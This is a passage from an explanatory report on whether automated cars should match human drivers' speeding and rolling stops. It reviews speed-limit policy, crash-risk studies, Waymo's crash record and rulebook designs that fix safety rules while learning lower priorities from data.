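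NTSB found no strong evidence that the 85th-percentile speed is the safest on all types of road. The early research used self-reported crashes on rural highways with two or four lanes. Speed surveys also count only vehicles, so they miss pedestrians who have stopped crossing the road because traffic is too fast. Officials in cities that wanted lower limits to protect pedestrians told NTSB that state policies based on the 85th percentile often made this difficult. NTSB estimated that 49 percent of fatal speeding-related crashes in cities in 2015 happened on state-operated roads, where cities can't change the limit themselves.

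The most important criticism for machines is that the standard moves. If engineers raise a limit to match drivers, drivers may go faster, and the next survey may then justify a higher limit. In the worst case, the 85th-percentile speed is always 6 km/h above the posted limit, so a limit of 50 becomes 56 after the first review, 62 after the second and 68 after the third. The limit rises even though no driver's attitude to the law has changed and each survey has measured speeds correctly. If mean speed rises in proportion, the power model with an exponent of 4 predicts more than twice as many fatal crashes at a limit of 62 as at 50.

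Real drivers respond less. Let a be the share of each change in the limit that shows up in their speeds. The first review raises the limit by 6 km/h, which raises speeds by 6a. The next review raises the limit by 6a, the one after that by 6a², and so on. If a is less than 1, the increases add up to 6/(1 − a), and the limit settles. Elvik and colleagues list the speeds before and after many changes of limit, including the first four rows below. The last row comes from a study of rural highways in Utah that NTSB describes.

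| Place | Change in limit | Change in mean speed | a | Where a limit of 50 km/h would settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 110 to 130 km/h | +3.3 km/h | 0.17 | 57 km/h |
| Hungary | 80 to 90 km/h | +2.1 km/h | 0.21 | 58 km/h |
| Turkey | 100 to 110 km/h | +3.3 km/h | 0.33 | 59 km/h |
| Norway | 80 to 70 km/h | −4.1 km/h | 0.41 | 60 km/h |
| Utah | 75 to 80 mph | +3.1 mph | 0.62 | 66 km/h |

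The last column is only illustrative, because these studies measured mean speeds on particular roads and the 85th percentile may respond differently. On one Israeli road, the mean speed fell after the limit rose. But speeds usually move in the same direction as the limit and by less, so they do climb, but the climb eventually stops.

The formula also leaves out the effect on other roads. In Utah, speeds rose by 2.6 mph at three nearby locations where the limit had stayed at 75. One explanation is that drivers who have got used to a high speed underestimate their speed afterward and don't slow down enough. Engineers who then survey those roads could find grounds for raising the limits there too.

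Texas raised the speed limit on a 45-mile stretch of State Highway 130 from 70 to 75 mph in 2011 and to 80 mph in 2012. That looks like the cycle NTSB describes, but the dates alone don't show that the first increase caused the second.

Defenders of the practice can point out that a limit far below the speed people actually drive may not work. Elvik and colleagues include three American cases in which the limit was lower than engineers had recommended. Where the limit fell by 8 km/h, mean speed fell by 9.5 km/h and injury crashes fell by 39 percent. Where it fell by 16 km/h, mean speed fell by 6 km/h but injury crashes rose by 45 percent. Where it fell by 24 km/h, speeds hardly changed and injury crashes roughly doubled, although that estimate is very uncertain. The stretches of road were short, but the results suggest that even if drivers' behavior is a poor guide to what the limit should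 be, it is useful evidence about whether a limit will work.

### How the manual changed

NTSB recommended dropping the advice to set limits within 5 mph of the 85th percentile speed and basing urban limits on what a human body can survive in a crash. The manual's next edition, published in December 2023, partly adopted these recommendations. NACTO, an association of city transport officials, includes the new text in its briefing *MUTCD Update #2 Speed Guide for Members* (2024). Engineers must now consider the road's context, and they should look at six factors, including land use, pedestrian activity, crash history and the speeds people drive at. If drivers go well above the limit and the context doesn't support a higher one, engineers should consider changing the road's design or its enforcement.

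According to the Institute of Transportation Engineers' guide *Setting Speed Limits*, the old advice still applies to freeways, expressways and rural highways, but only after engineers have considered the other factors and practical ways of managing speed. FHWA, the federal agency that publishes the manual, reports in *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2026) that a March 2026 revision made no substantive changes. SSTI's *More states are moving away from the 85th percentile rule* (2025) describes Ohio as one of several states considering lower limits where people walk and cycle.

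Engineers who follow the new text treat widespread speeding as a reason to review the road. Similarly, a car could report a widely ignored stop sign while still stopping at it.

### A fleet that matches traffic

Nobody appears to have measured how a large fleet of automated cars affects average speed, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea. If people average 55 km/h on a street with a limit of 50, and automated cars match that average exactly, the average stays at 55 however many automated cars there are.

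Small errors in matching can add up, though. Let f be the automated share of traffic, and suppose these cars drive k km/h above the average, perhaps because their software pays more attention to the cars that overtake them. People also adjust to traffic, so let their average speed be (1 − c) times the speed they would prefer, d, plus c times the average speed of all traffic, m. Then

m = f(m + k) + (1 − f)[(1 − c)d + cm],

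which gives m = d + fk/[(1 − f)(1 − c)].

With k = 1 and c = 0.5, the average speed rises by 0.5 km/h when a fifth of cars are automated, by 2 km/h when half are, and by 18 km/h when nine in ten are. As more cars copy traffic, fewer people are left whose own preferences keep the average from drifting. An error of 1 km/h in the other direction would lower the average by the same amounts. In Tesla's figures from Europe, its cars rarely went faster than the median of the vehicles around them, which suggests that the error could well be downward. But that comparison would mean little on a street where most of those vehicles ran the same software. A ceiling tied to the posted limit, like the 10 percent cap on Tesla's speed offset in Europe, would stop an upward drift.

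A fleet that keeps to the limit lowers the average speed. If a fifth of the cars on the same street drive at 50 and people ignore them, the average falls from 55 to 54. If people adjust halfway to the traffic, as before, it falls to about 53.3. With an exponent of 4, the power model predicts 7 percent fewer fatal crashes in the first case and 12 percent fewer in the second. The real benefit could be smaller because the cars would differ more in speed. In *Speed and road safety*, Elvik (2014) reports that greater differences in speed are associated with more crashes, but that nobody can yet model the relationship mathematically.

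The two kinds of fleet would also affect speed limits differently wherever engineers still set them by the 85th percentile. Suppose more than 15 percent of cars always drive 10 percent above the limit. The 85th-percentile speed on a 50 km/h street is then at least 55. If engineers raise the limit to 55, those cars will drive at 60.5, and the next review could raise the limit to match. A fixed offset in software would produce exactly the worst case that was only assumed for human drivers.

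Automated cars that keep to the limit have much less influence on the 85th percentile than speeding ones, which could raise the legal limit even as a minority of traffic. If 43 percent of human drivers exceed the limit, as on British 30 mph roads, and don't change their behavior, law-abiding automated cars would have to make up about 65 percent of traffic before the 85th-percentile speed fell to the limit. Even if they were a small majority of traffic, they might not stop the legal limit from rising.

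A company that retrains its cars on recent traffic has the same problem with its data. Once its cars are common, the recordings partly show how its own earlier software drove. The company could leave out automated cars, but the human drivers in the remaining recordings would still have adjusted their speed to those cars.

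## Whether a law-abiding car is safer among drivers who break the law

Dmitri Dolgov defended letting Google's cars exceed the speed limit on the grounds that driving slower than the surrounding traffic can be dangerous. Tesla's study of its cars' speeds in Europe rests on much the same assumption. If the claim is true, even a car that ranks avoiding collisions first should speed wherever most people do. Much of the support for the claim goes back to one American study of rural highways.

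### Solomon's curve

Solomon (1964), in *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle*, compared about 10,000 drivers who had crashed on 600 miles of highway with 290,000 drivers whose speeds were measured by hidden devices on the same roads. For each speed, he divided the number of drivers who crashed by the miles all drivers covered at that speed. At about 50 mph, for example, 911 drivers crashed in daylight over 715 million miles, or 127 per 100 million miles.

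| Speed before the crash | Share of daytime miles | Drivers in crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 22 mph or less | 0.1% | 43,238 |
| 23–32 mph | 1.0% | 1,147 |
| 38–42 mph | 9.0% | 223 |
| 48–52 mph | 25.7% | 127 |
| 58–62 mph | 16.7% | 95 |
| 63–72 mph | 11.1% | 84 |
| 73 mph or more | 1.4% | 139 |

Solomon concluded that a driver's crash risk follows a U-shaped curve, lowest near the average speed of traffic and higher for anyone driving faster or slower. His daytime figures fit that conclusion loosely, since the average speed was 52 mph but the crash rate was lowest at around 65 mph. A car programmed to match the lowest point in those figures would drive about 13 mph faster than average.

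The type of road may explain part of this. Four-lane highways had a much lower crash rate than two-lane ones, so if people drove faster on them, fast drivers would look safer than they were. Speed also made crashes deadlier. Deaths per 100 million miles rose from about 3 at 50 mph to 5 at around 65 mph and 31 at 73 mph or more.

The slow end of the curve has a bigger problem, because Solomon counted the crashes that happened during turns but very few of the miles that people drive while turning. Cars going 22 mph or less covered 0.1 percent of the miles but made up a fifth of the vehicles in daytime crashes, even without counting those standing still. Hardly anyone chooses to cruise at 20 mph on an open highway, so many of these drivers were probably turning, stopping or pulling out. Solomon's devices, however, measured normal traffic away from intersections and driveways. If every car had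 covered just 1 percent of its distance that slowly, there would have been about 11 times as many slow miles, and the rate in the table's first row would have been about 91 percent lower.

Solomon recognized part of the problem. He accepted that up to half of the crashes at 10 to 30 mph might have happened at intersections, but argued that removing them would barely change the curve. The arithmetic is right, since half of 43,238 is still very large, but removing those crashes doesn't account for the missing miles, and it leaves in the crashes at driveways. The speeds of the crashed cars were also estimates by police, witnesses or the drivers themselves. About 21 percent of the reports had no estimate, so Solomon filled in the missing speeds using data from similar drivers and vehicles.

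### What happened when researchers removed the turning cars

A team in Indiana measured traffic with sensors in the pavement and sent trained investigators to 114 crashes, 44 percent of which involved turning vehicles. The Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998) reports that when the researchers excluded those crashes, risk hardly varied among cars within 15 mph of the average speed. Cars much faster or slower than that still had about six times the average crash rate.

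A self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit is usually well within that range. If traffic averages 70 mph in a 65 mph zone, the car is 5 mph slower than average. The Indiana result therefore gives it little reason to speed up, though a car driving at 45 mph would have more.

In *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (1997), Kloeden, McLean and colleagues avoided Solomon's mismatch by comparing crashed cars with others at the same place. They worked out how fast 151 cars in Adelaide, Australia, had been going before crashes that injured or killed someone. For each one, they used a laser gun to measure the speeds of four other cars traveling in the same direction at the same site, time of day and day of the week. Where the limit was 60 km/h, risk doubled with every 5 km/h above 60, so a car at 70 had about four times the risk of a car at 60. Nearly a quarter of the crashed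 cars had been going faster than 72 km/h, compared with 2 percent of ordinary traffic, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Risk was lowest near or below the median speed.

*Reanalysis of travelling speed and the risk of crash involvement in Adelaide* (Kloeden, McLean and Glonek, 2002) confirmed the approximate doubling with a different statistical model. *Travelling Speed and Risk of Crash Involvement on Rural Roads* (2001) reports no evidence that slower cars on country roads were at greater risk, though it acknowledges several possible problems with its estimates. Reconstructing a crash gives a less precise speed than a laser gun does, and random errors would make more of the crashed cars look unusually fast or unusually slow. Such errors would tend to create a U-shaped risk curve where none exists, which makes the lack of evidence for higher risk among slower cars more convincing.

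The Adelaide data don't settle what a law-abiding car should do among speeders, because the typical driver there was already going about 60 km/h, the legal limit. People who drive slowly may also be careful in other ways that a machine isn't.

Not every later study agreed. In 1990, Harkey, Robertson and Davis found a U-shaped curve on urban roads even after excluding crashes at intersections, but they relied on police estimates of speed. Aarts and van Schagen (2006), in *Driving speed and the risk of road crashes*, reviewed the research and found that cars moving faster than surrounding traffic had a higher crash rate "without exception", but called the evidence on much slower cars inconclusive. *How do speed differences affect road safety*, published later by the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, attributes the older results to maneuvering cars and concludes that slower drivers have neither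 a higher nor a lower risk than average.

### Overtaking

The best argument for matching the speed of traffic does not depend on Solomon's data. In 1971, Ezra Hauer showed that a driver overtakes or is overtaken least often when she travels at the median speed.

Suppose 600 cars an hour travel one way along a road at 55 km/h. A car that keeps to the 50 km/h limit takes 12 minutes to cover 10 km, about 1.1 minutes longer than the others, so roughly 11 of them catch up with it. Over the same distance, a car going 60 km/h catches up with about nine, and a car going 55 km/h has no such encounters. If every encounter carries some danger, the law-abiding car creates danger that it could avoid by speeding up to match the traffic.

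The danger of obeying the law among drivers who break it is harder to gauge. According to the Federal Highway Administration, fewer than a third of all American crashes in 1996, and only 5 percent of fatal ones, involved two or more vehicles traveling in the same direction. Many of these same-direction crashes probably happened when someone slowed or stopped for a good reason and the driver behind was too close or too fast. The count leaves out crashes in which an overtaking driver hits an oncoming car, which are also relevant.

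A slow car may also endanger other people. That could explain why roads where speeds differ more have more crashes even though, according to SWOV, slow drivers have no higher risk themselves. If two impatient drivers collide while trying to pass a car holding to 50, a study that counts only the slow car's crashes would miss the collision.

### The early automated cars that people kept hitting

In 2015, researchers at the University of Michigan compared crashes of test cars from Google, Delphi and Audi with national figures for ordinary vehicles. The automated cars appeared to crash about twice as often, even after the researchers adjusted for unreported crashes. The automated cars were not at fault in any of their crashes, and the injuries tended to be less severe. The Christian Science Monitor's *Should driverless vehicles break the law to increase safety?* attributed the higher rate to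 how closely the cars followed the rules.

The findings it reported don't establish that. Brandon Schoettle, one of the Michigan researchers, said that the cars reacted a little faster than people, which caught drivers behind them off guard, and sometimes stopped or slowed where a human might not. This behavior made the cars hard to predict, but a car can brake more predictably without speeding.

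The comparison was also small, since the test cars had covered 1.2 million miles. Human drivers in four urban areas had about four police-reported crashes per million miles, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a later study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. At that rate, people would have had about five crashes over the same distance as the test cars, so a difference of a few crashes could easily be chance.

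Reporting rules also made the comparison harder. California required companies to report any damage to a test car, while people often don't report even serious crashes. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd read the descriptions of the Google crashes and counted only those that met the threshold for a police report. By that measure, Google's cars crashed 64 percent less often than human drivers. The apparent doubling is therefore poor evidence that obeying the law is dangerous.

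In the running example, 80 of 100 drivers roll through a stop sign, so someone following a self-driving car may expect it to roll too and hit it when it stops. The collision would probably be slow, but the risk comes from obeying the law, and improving the car's perception could not remove it entirely.

### The crashes that come from human priorities

A car that copies human priorities may also have the crashes those priorities cause. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes an analysis of more than 5,000 police-reported crashes, from a national sample in which someone called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed towing. The researchers read the case files and sorted the driver-related factors into errors of perception, prediction, decision and execution, plus incapacity, such as drunkenness or falling asleep.

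The researchers then imagined that every vehicle drove itself, had perfect perception and was never incapacitated, but otherwise made the same choices as human drivers. Such cars would avoid the 23 percent of crashes caused only by perception errors and the 10 percent that involved an incapacitated driver. The other two-thirds might still happen. Decisions such as speeding, driving aggressively or following too closely contributed to about 40 percent of all crashes. The lead researcher, Alexandra Mueller, concluded that designers would have to put safety above passengers' preferences.

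The 40 percent figure isn't an estimate of how many crashes obeying the law would prevent. Many of those crashes had other causes too, and the category includes driving too slowly for the conditions. A speeding computer might also react in time where a speeding person wouldn't. Still, better sensors wouldn't change the driving choices that played a part in these crashes.

Bellon reports in *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* that an industry consortium, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, replied that autonomous cars could avoid 72 percent of crashes. The consortium argued that companies already program their cars to prevent more complex errors, such as a bad evasive maneuver. It also called any such estimate "fundamentally speculative", a description that presumably covers its own 72 percent figure.

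IIHS and the consortium disagreed less than the gap between their figures would imply. IIHS asked what would happen if cars made decisions the way people do, and the consortium answered that companies were designing them to make better ones. Neither figure supports copying how people trade safety against time, nor does either show what happens when a careful car shares the road with human drivers.

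### Waymo's record among human drivers

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, now provides much better evidence from mixed traffic. Teoh and colleagues studied Waymo's cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. IIHS released the study in July 2026 as a preprint submitted to a journal.

They started with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA about automated vehicles of all makes. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, plus two with unusable descriptions, which left 736. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel.

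Those cars had driven about 50 million miles. The researchers compared their crashes with police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars didn't yet operate. A ratio below 1 in the table means Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than human drivers did.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% interval |
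|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Hit at an angle or from the side | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Injured someone | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. If its driving regularly surprised people behind it, its cars should be hit from behind more often than human drivers are. They were hit 40 percent less often, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. These figures make a large increase unlikely. The reduction was much smaller than for hitting the vehicle ahead, which makes sense because a car has less control over whether another driver hits it from behind.

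Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, based on two crashes.

Several features of the study could exaggerate Waymo's advantage or hide part of it. What a reasonable person would report is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" against the company. Waymo drove in only part of each urban area. Nearly half of its crashes happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes, so it may have driven more on slow streets, where crashes are milder. Empty cars also improve Waymo's injury figure, since 31 of the 64 had nobody inside to hurt.

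### Why Waymo's record doesn't settle the question

The 68 percent figure doesn't separate the effect of obeying the law from the effect of better perception. A Waymo car has sensors all around it and never drives drunk, tired or while reading a text message. IIHS's announcement of the result, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), quotes its president, David Harkey, contrasting the cars with people "who can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". None of those faults is a decision to break the law to save time. A Waymo car that matched the speed of speeding traffic might have crashed more or less often than the real ones did.

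The 2020 estimate was that perfect perception and sobriety would remove a third of crashes, and Waymo had about two-thirds fewer. Better priorities don't necessarily explain the difference, because the 2020 sample contained more serious crashes and the estimate assumed that every vehicle was automated. Waymo's software may also be better than people at predicting what others will do and at steering to avoid crashes, which are skills rather than priorities.

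Teoh and colleagues also didn't measure how strictly the cars obeyed the law. Dolgov had earlier defended speeding, but by late 2015 The Christian Science Monitor was reporting that Google still held that its cars should observe the speed limit, while its engineers tried to make them more assertive. Dolgov compared their driving at the time to that of "a cautious student driver or a grandma". Assertive driving can be legal, but a crash rate doesn't show which rules a car kept. The NTSB has opened an investigation into a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

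So the record contradicts one version of the argument for copying human drivers, that automated cars are bound to crash more if they drive differently from the people around them. It can't show whether the same cars would be safer with a different speed policy.

### The same car under two speed policies

A direct test would run one driving system under two policies on the same roads. Each day, a computer would randomly assign each car either to stay within the speed limit or to match traffic up to, say, 10 percent above it. Sensors, software and streets would then be the same on average for both policies, so any lasting difference in crashes would come from the policy.

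If the cars had Waymo's rate of 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles under one policy and a rate 20 percent higher under the other, the test would need about 670 million miles of driving for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a doubling in how often other drivers rear-end the car would take about 170 million miles. Waymo drove about 40 million driverless miles in 2024, though its mileage has grown quickly since.

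The researchers would also have to count crashes that don't involve the test cars, because a slow car might cause a collision between two others. They could assign each road one policy for a week at a time and compare all the crashes there. This would work only where the test cars made up enough of the traffic to affect it.

Regulators may refuse to let a company break the speed limit for an experiment, but the company could test part of the question legally. On roads where people already average the limit, half of its cars could drive at the limit and half 5 mph below it. If the slower cars had no more crashes than the others, the claim that falling behind traffic is dangerous would be much weaker. The result might not carry over to roads where people usually speed, because drivers there might be less patient with a slow car.

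Companies could run a similar test at stop signs by varying how gradually their cars brake before a full stop. Rear-facing sensors would record how close the following driver came and how hard she had to brake, so engineers could learn a lot from near misses before anyone was hit.

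## Fixing the top of the hierarchy and learning the rest

Until somebody runs such tests, a company has to give its cars an order of priority, but it doesn't have to take the whole order from one source. People can decide the top priorities, and a program can learn the rest from drivers or passengers, as long as nothing it learns overrides those decisions.

Censi and colleagues sketch a rulebook for an automated taxi in which engineers write the rules on human safety at the top, while some rules at the bottom are learned from observed behavior. They argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should be set in national or global regulation, after an informed public debate, rather than by engineers. They consider the order of the groups below human safety open for discussion.

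### Extending a rulebook without undoing it

Suppose a regulator decides only that avoiding collisions ranks above everything else at the stop sign. Making a full stop and saving time both rank below it, but neither ranks above the other, so the rulebook leaves stopping and rolling unranked. Censi and colleagues define three operations that an engineer or a learning program can use to fill such gaps.

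Refining priorities means ranking two rules that had no order between them, such as the full stop and travel time.

Merging combines rules of equal rank into a single rule, for example by adding the speed at the stop line and the seconds spent, each multiplied by a positive weight. A program could learn the weights from drivers. The weights would determine whether the car stops or rolls, but no weight would make it accept a collision to save time, because the collision rule still ranks above the merged one.

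Adding a rule means putting it below all the others, as an engineer might do with a rule about gentle braking. A rule inserted higher up could reverse an existing preference. For example, if the rulebook prefers a full stop to a rolling stop and the engineer ranks a new rule against delaying following drivers above the rule that favors the full stop, the rulebook could prefer the rolling stop instead.

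The guarantee that a new priority never reverses an existing strict comparison holds for all three operations. It doesn't cover adding a rule near the top, where a regulator would probably want to put a safety rule after an unexpected crash. After such an addition, someone has to recheck the old comparisons.

In one of their examples, an obstacle blocks part of the car's lane. The car can get stuck behind it, squeeze past inside the lane, cross the lane line to leave more room, or cross the line on a longer path. The rulebook's highest priority is to avoid getting stuck, and its lowest is to keep the path short. Staying in the lane and leaving enough room rank between these, but neither ranks above the other. This partial order rules out getting stuck and taking the longer path, but leaves open whether to squeeze past or cross the line. Data about local drivers could settle that choice without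 reinstating either rejected path.

### Whether bad data can compromise safety

Censi and colleagues claim that with the safety rules on top, a car can adapt to local driving without ever compromising safety, "not even with adversarial data" (data chosen to mislead the program). The logic is sound when the outcomes are known. If one trajectory hits somebody and another doesn't, the lower rules can't change which one ranks higher.

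However, a car has to compare predicted outcomes. Censi and colleagues suggest learning the minimum distance to keep from an obstacle. Suppose drivers in some city pass cyclists with 50 cm to spare, and the car learns that 50 cm is enough. The car predicts that a cyclist will ride straight, so passing her at that distance scores zero on the collision rule. If she swerves around a pothole, the car hits her. The collision rule kept its rank, but the learned distance left too little margin to protect her when the prediction failed.

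A designer could make the top-ranked rule a limit on the predicted probability of a collision. The rule would need a threshold, because if every difference in risk counted, the car would always choose the more cautious trajectory and would hardly move. Somebody has to choose that threshold and keep the learning program from changing it.

The stop sign has the same loophole. Suppose the full stop ranks above travel time, but the program may learn which speed counts as stopped. If most drivers cross the line at 8 km/h, it might learn to count that as stopped. Rolling through and stopping fully would then both score zero on the stop rule, and the program would choose to roll through because it's faster. A regulator who fixes a rule therefore also has to fix the numbers in it. Chang and colleagues tuned the numbers in their rules to match people's judgments, starting with the highest-ranked rules,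 but this raised agreement only from 80.9 to 81.8 percent. Such tuning is a reasonable way to improve a benchmark, but in a car it would let data change the part that is supposed to be fixed.

### Preferences that can't outrank a rule

Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, use people's preferences to rank only behavior that obeys the rules. They write traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities such as speed change over time. Each run of the car gets a margin for each rule, which is positive if the run keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. The program multiplies these margins by positive weights learned from people's choices. When a run has to satisfy several rules together, its score is the smallest weighted margin.

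Suppose a car must pass parked vehicles at no more than 30 km/h and at least 1 meter away. The last column shows an ordinary weighted sum for comparison.

| Run | Speed margin | Distance margin | Score, weights 1 and 1 | Score, weights 0.1 and 1 | Sum, weights 0.1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h, 1.5 m away | +5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 28 km/h, 2.5 m away | +2 | +1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
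| 33 km/h, 4 m away | −3 | +3 | −3 | −0.3 | 2.7 |

Changing the weights reverses the order of the two legal runs, so the program can learn which one a passenger prefers. The speeding run's score stays negative under any weights, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign. Under the weighted sum, by contrast, the speeding run wins because its large distance makes up for its speed. If a passenger says she prefers the speeding run, Karagulle and colleagues' program can't satisfy that preference, so it looks for weights that fit as many of her other choices as possible.

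Eight people aged 25 to 35 took part in each of two tests of the method, one with a simulated stop sign and one with a simulated crosswalk. Participants chose between runs in fifty pairs, and every run obeyed the rules. The program learned from 35 pairs and predicted the choices in the other 15. It was right 77.0 percent of the time at the stop sign and 91.4 percent at the crosswalk. Two standard methods without the guarantee scored 75.7 and 76.7 percent at the stop sign, and 88.4 and 88.7 percent at the crosswalk. The guarantee therefore did not reduce accuracy, though with so few participants the small gains are little evidence of an improvement.

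The methods differed much more when the researchers paired legal runs with illegal ones at the stop sign, using one participant's data. Their method chose the legal run every time, as its design guarantees. The standard methods, trained only on legal runs, chose it in 40 and 31 percent of the pairs, which is worse than chance. After the researchers added fifty mixed pairs to the training data, those figures rose to 87 and 100 percent. A standard method can therefore learn the rule from examples, but only if they include violations, and even then it isn't guaranteed to choose the legal run in a new pair.

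Participants never saw a rolling stop, so the study doesn't show how many would have wanted one or how they would feel about a car that always came to a full stop.

The rule requiring a full stop also needed special treatment. A car can't go slower than zero, so its margin on that rule can never be positive, and every legal run would have scored zero. Karagulle and colleagues replaced the margin with plus infinity for stopping and minus infinity for not stopping. This lets the program rank different ways of stopping, but a car that rolls through at 1 km/h scores the same as one that drives through at 40 km/h, which is the all-or-nothing scoring that Censi and colleagues warn against.

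The method has a related weakness when every available run breaks some rule. Suppose the car in the table can only choose between the speeding run and one at 25 km/h that passes half a meter from the parked vehicles. With weights of 1 and 1, the scores are −3 and −0.5, so the car passes too close. With weights of 0.1 and 1, the scores are −0.3 and −0.5, so it speeds. Weights learned from someone's preferences about legal driving would therefore determine which law the car breaks. A rulebook avoids this because it can rank the fixed rules against each other, so a designer has good reason to combine the two methods.

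*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) extends the guarantee to complete rankings and to demonstrations. It also gives a way to search for the best possible weights, whereas the earlier method mostly tried random ones. In one experiment, the program learned from three Formula 1 races at Monza which features of a race go with a good result, then correctly ordered 85.3 percent of the pairs of drivers in the 2025 race. When the researchers left lap times out of the formula, accuracy rose to 90.2 percent on the three earlier races but fell to 64.7 percent on the 2025 race. Good weights can't make up for a missing rule, and the researchers acknowledge that experts still have to write the formulas.

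### What agreement with human judgments justifies

Chang and colleagues ordered the rules in their ScenicRules benchmark by hand. Rules about immediate danger to people come first, followed by rules about keeping to the road and its correct side. The middle ranks cover rules that make traffic safer and smoother, rules that make the car predictable to others, and precautions against possible future risks. Progress toward the destination and passenger comfort come last.

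This order matched the North American annotators' group verdict on 80.9 percent of the pairs of driving clips, while the median annotator matched it on 84.1 percent. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to variation among people. A random forest, a machine learning method, reached only 82.3 percent after being trained on the judgments themselves. People who never saw the data can therefore write an order that matches these judgments about as well as a learned model does.

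The 84 percent figure is a useful benchmark, but a rulebook could in principle reach 100 percent, because the group's verdict on each pair is fixed. Refitting the order for each scenario raised agreement to about 86 percent, but some of that gain is probably overfitting. With immediate danger kept on top, the other four groups have 24 possible orders, and a scenario has only about 18 pairs on average, so the best of the 24 will fit some pairs by luck.

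Agreement of this kind is good evidence that an order isn't bizarre, but weak evidence for any particular priority in it, because a pair of clips tests a priority only if reversing it would change the verdict. Agreement also depends on the exact wording of the rules. When Chang and colleagues checked whether the car's center, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's verdict changed on 69 pairs and agreement fell by two points, although the order was the same.

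The test also left out progress and comfort, because the clips don't show them well. Chang and colleagues argue that including them wouldn't lower agreement, because both rank last. They may be right, but they are assuming the ranking a skeptic would question. The 80.9 percent agreement therefore doesn't show whether people rank the law above their own travel time. Even perfect agreement would show only what the annotators judged reasonable, and Hume's objection would still apply.

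Helou and colleagues, who collected the judgments, had also tried a version of the combined design. Their hand-written rulebook couldn't compare 118 of the 1,682 pairs, mostly because it didn't rank space on the car's left against space on its right. They used a small decision tree, trained on the annotators' choices, to decide those pairs. Overall agreement was 78.4 percent, about the same as the rulebook reached alone on the other pairs. The data had little influence because the experts' rules left so few pairs undecided.

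### Where the line falls at the stop sign

If the fixed part of the hierarchy ranks a full stop above travel time, the car will stop even though 80 of the 100 drivers rolled through the stop sign, and it would stop even if all 100 had. It could still learn how early to brake and where to come to rest from the 20 who stopped.

If only the collision rule is fixed, the program learns from data how to rank the full stop against travel time. It then calculates overwhelming odds that drivers put time first, as it did with no fixed rules, and the car rolls through the stop. Both cars rank safety first and learn the rest from people, so a company could describe them in the same words. The combined design doesn't settle the original dispute, which becomes a question of which rules to fix and which to learn.

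An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows why putting the law at the very top would be a mistake. Their planning software registered two vehicles that had suddenly appeared about 12 meters ahead, both moving slowly toward the car, which was traveling at 9.5 meters per second. With braking limited to 3.5 meters per second squared, the car needed about 12.9 meters to stop, so it had to hit one of them. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side, which protects the company from liability but makes the crash more severe.

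Most traffic law probably belongs in the fixed part of the hierarchy, below avoiding harm to people and above convenience. Stop signs and speed limits protect people who have no say in what the car learns from its owner. The experts and consultation respondents in earlier sections also mostly accepted exceptions for safety but not for a passenger's hurry. The car could still learn from data how to rank matters that mainly affect the passenger, such as how gently it brakes. Regulators can also set a limit and leave the choice below it open, as they did in Europe by capping Tesla's speed offset at 10 percent.

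Fixing the top of the hierarchy protects a pointless stop sign as much as a useful one. The fixed part therefore needs exceptions and a way for people to find out which rules are bad.

### Writing exceptions as rules

German traffic regulations generally forbid crossing a solid line but allow it in some situations, such as when something blocks the lane. A designer can write this exception into the rule, so that crossing the line scores zero when the lane is blocked and the opposite lane is clear. She can also leave the rule unchanged and rank another rule above it.

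Ranking covers cases that nobody foresaw, but it can easily allow too much. If progress ranks above the lane rule so that the car can pass a broken-down truck, the car will also cross a solid line to overtake a slow cyclist and arrive a few seconds earlier. The obstacle example from Censi and colleagues avoids this by splitting progress into two rules. Not getting stuck ranks above staying in the lane, and taking a short path ranks below it. The car may then cross the line to get past a truck but not to save time. The collision rule has to rank above both, so that the car waits for oncoming traffic.

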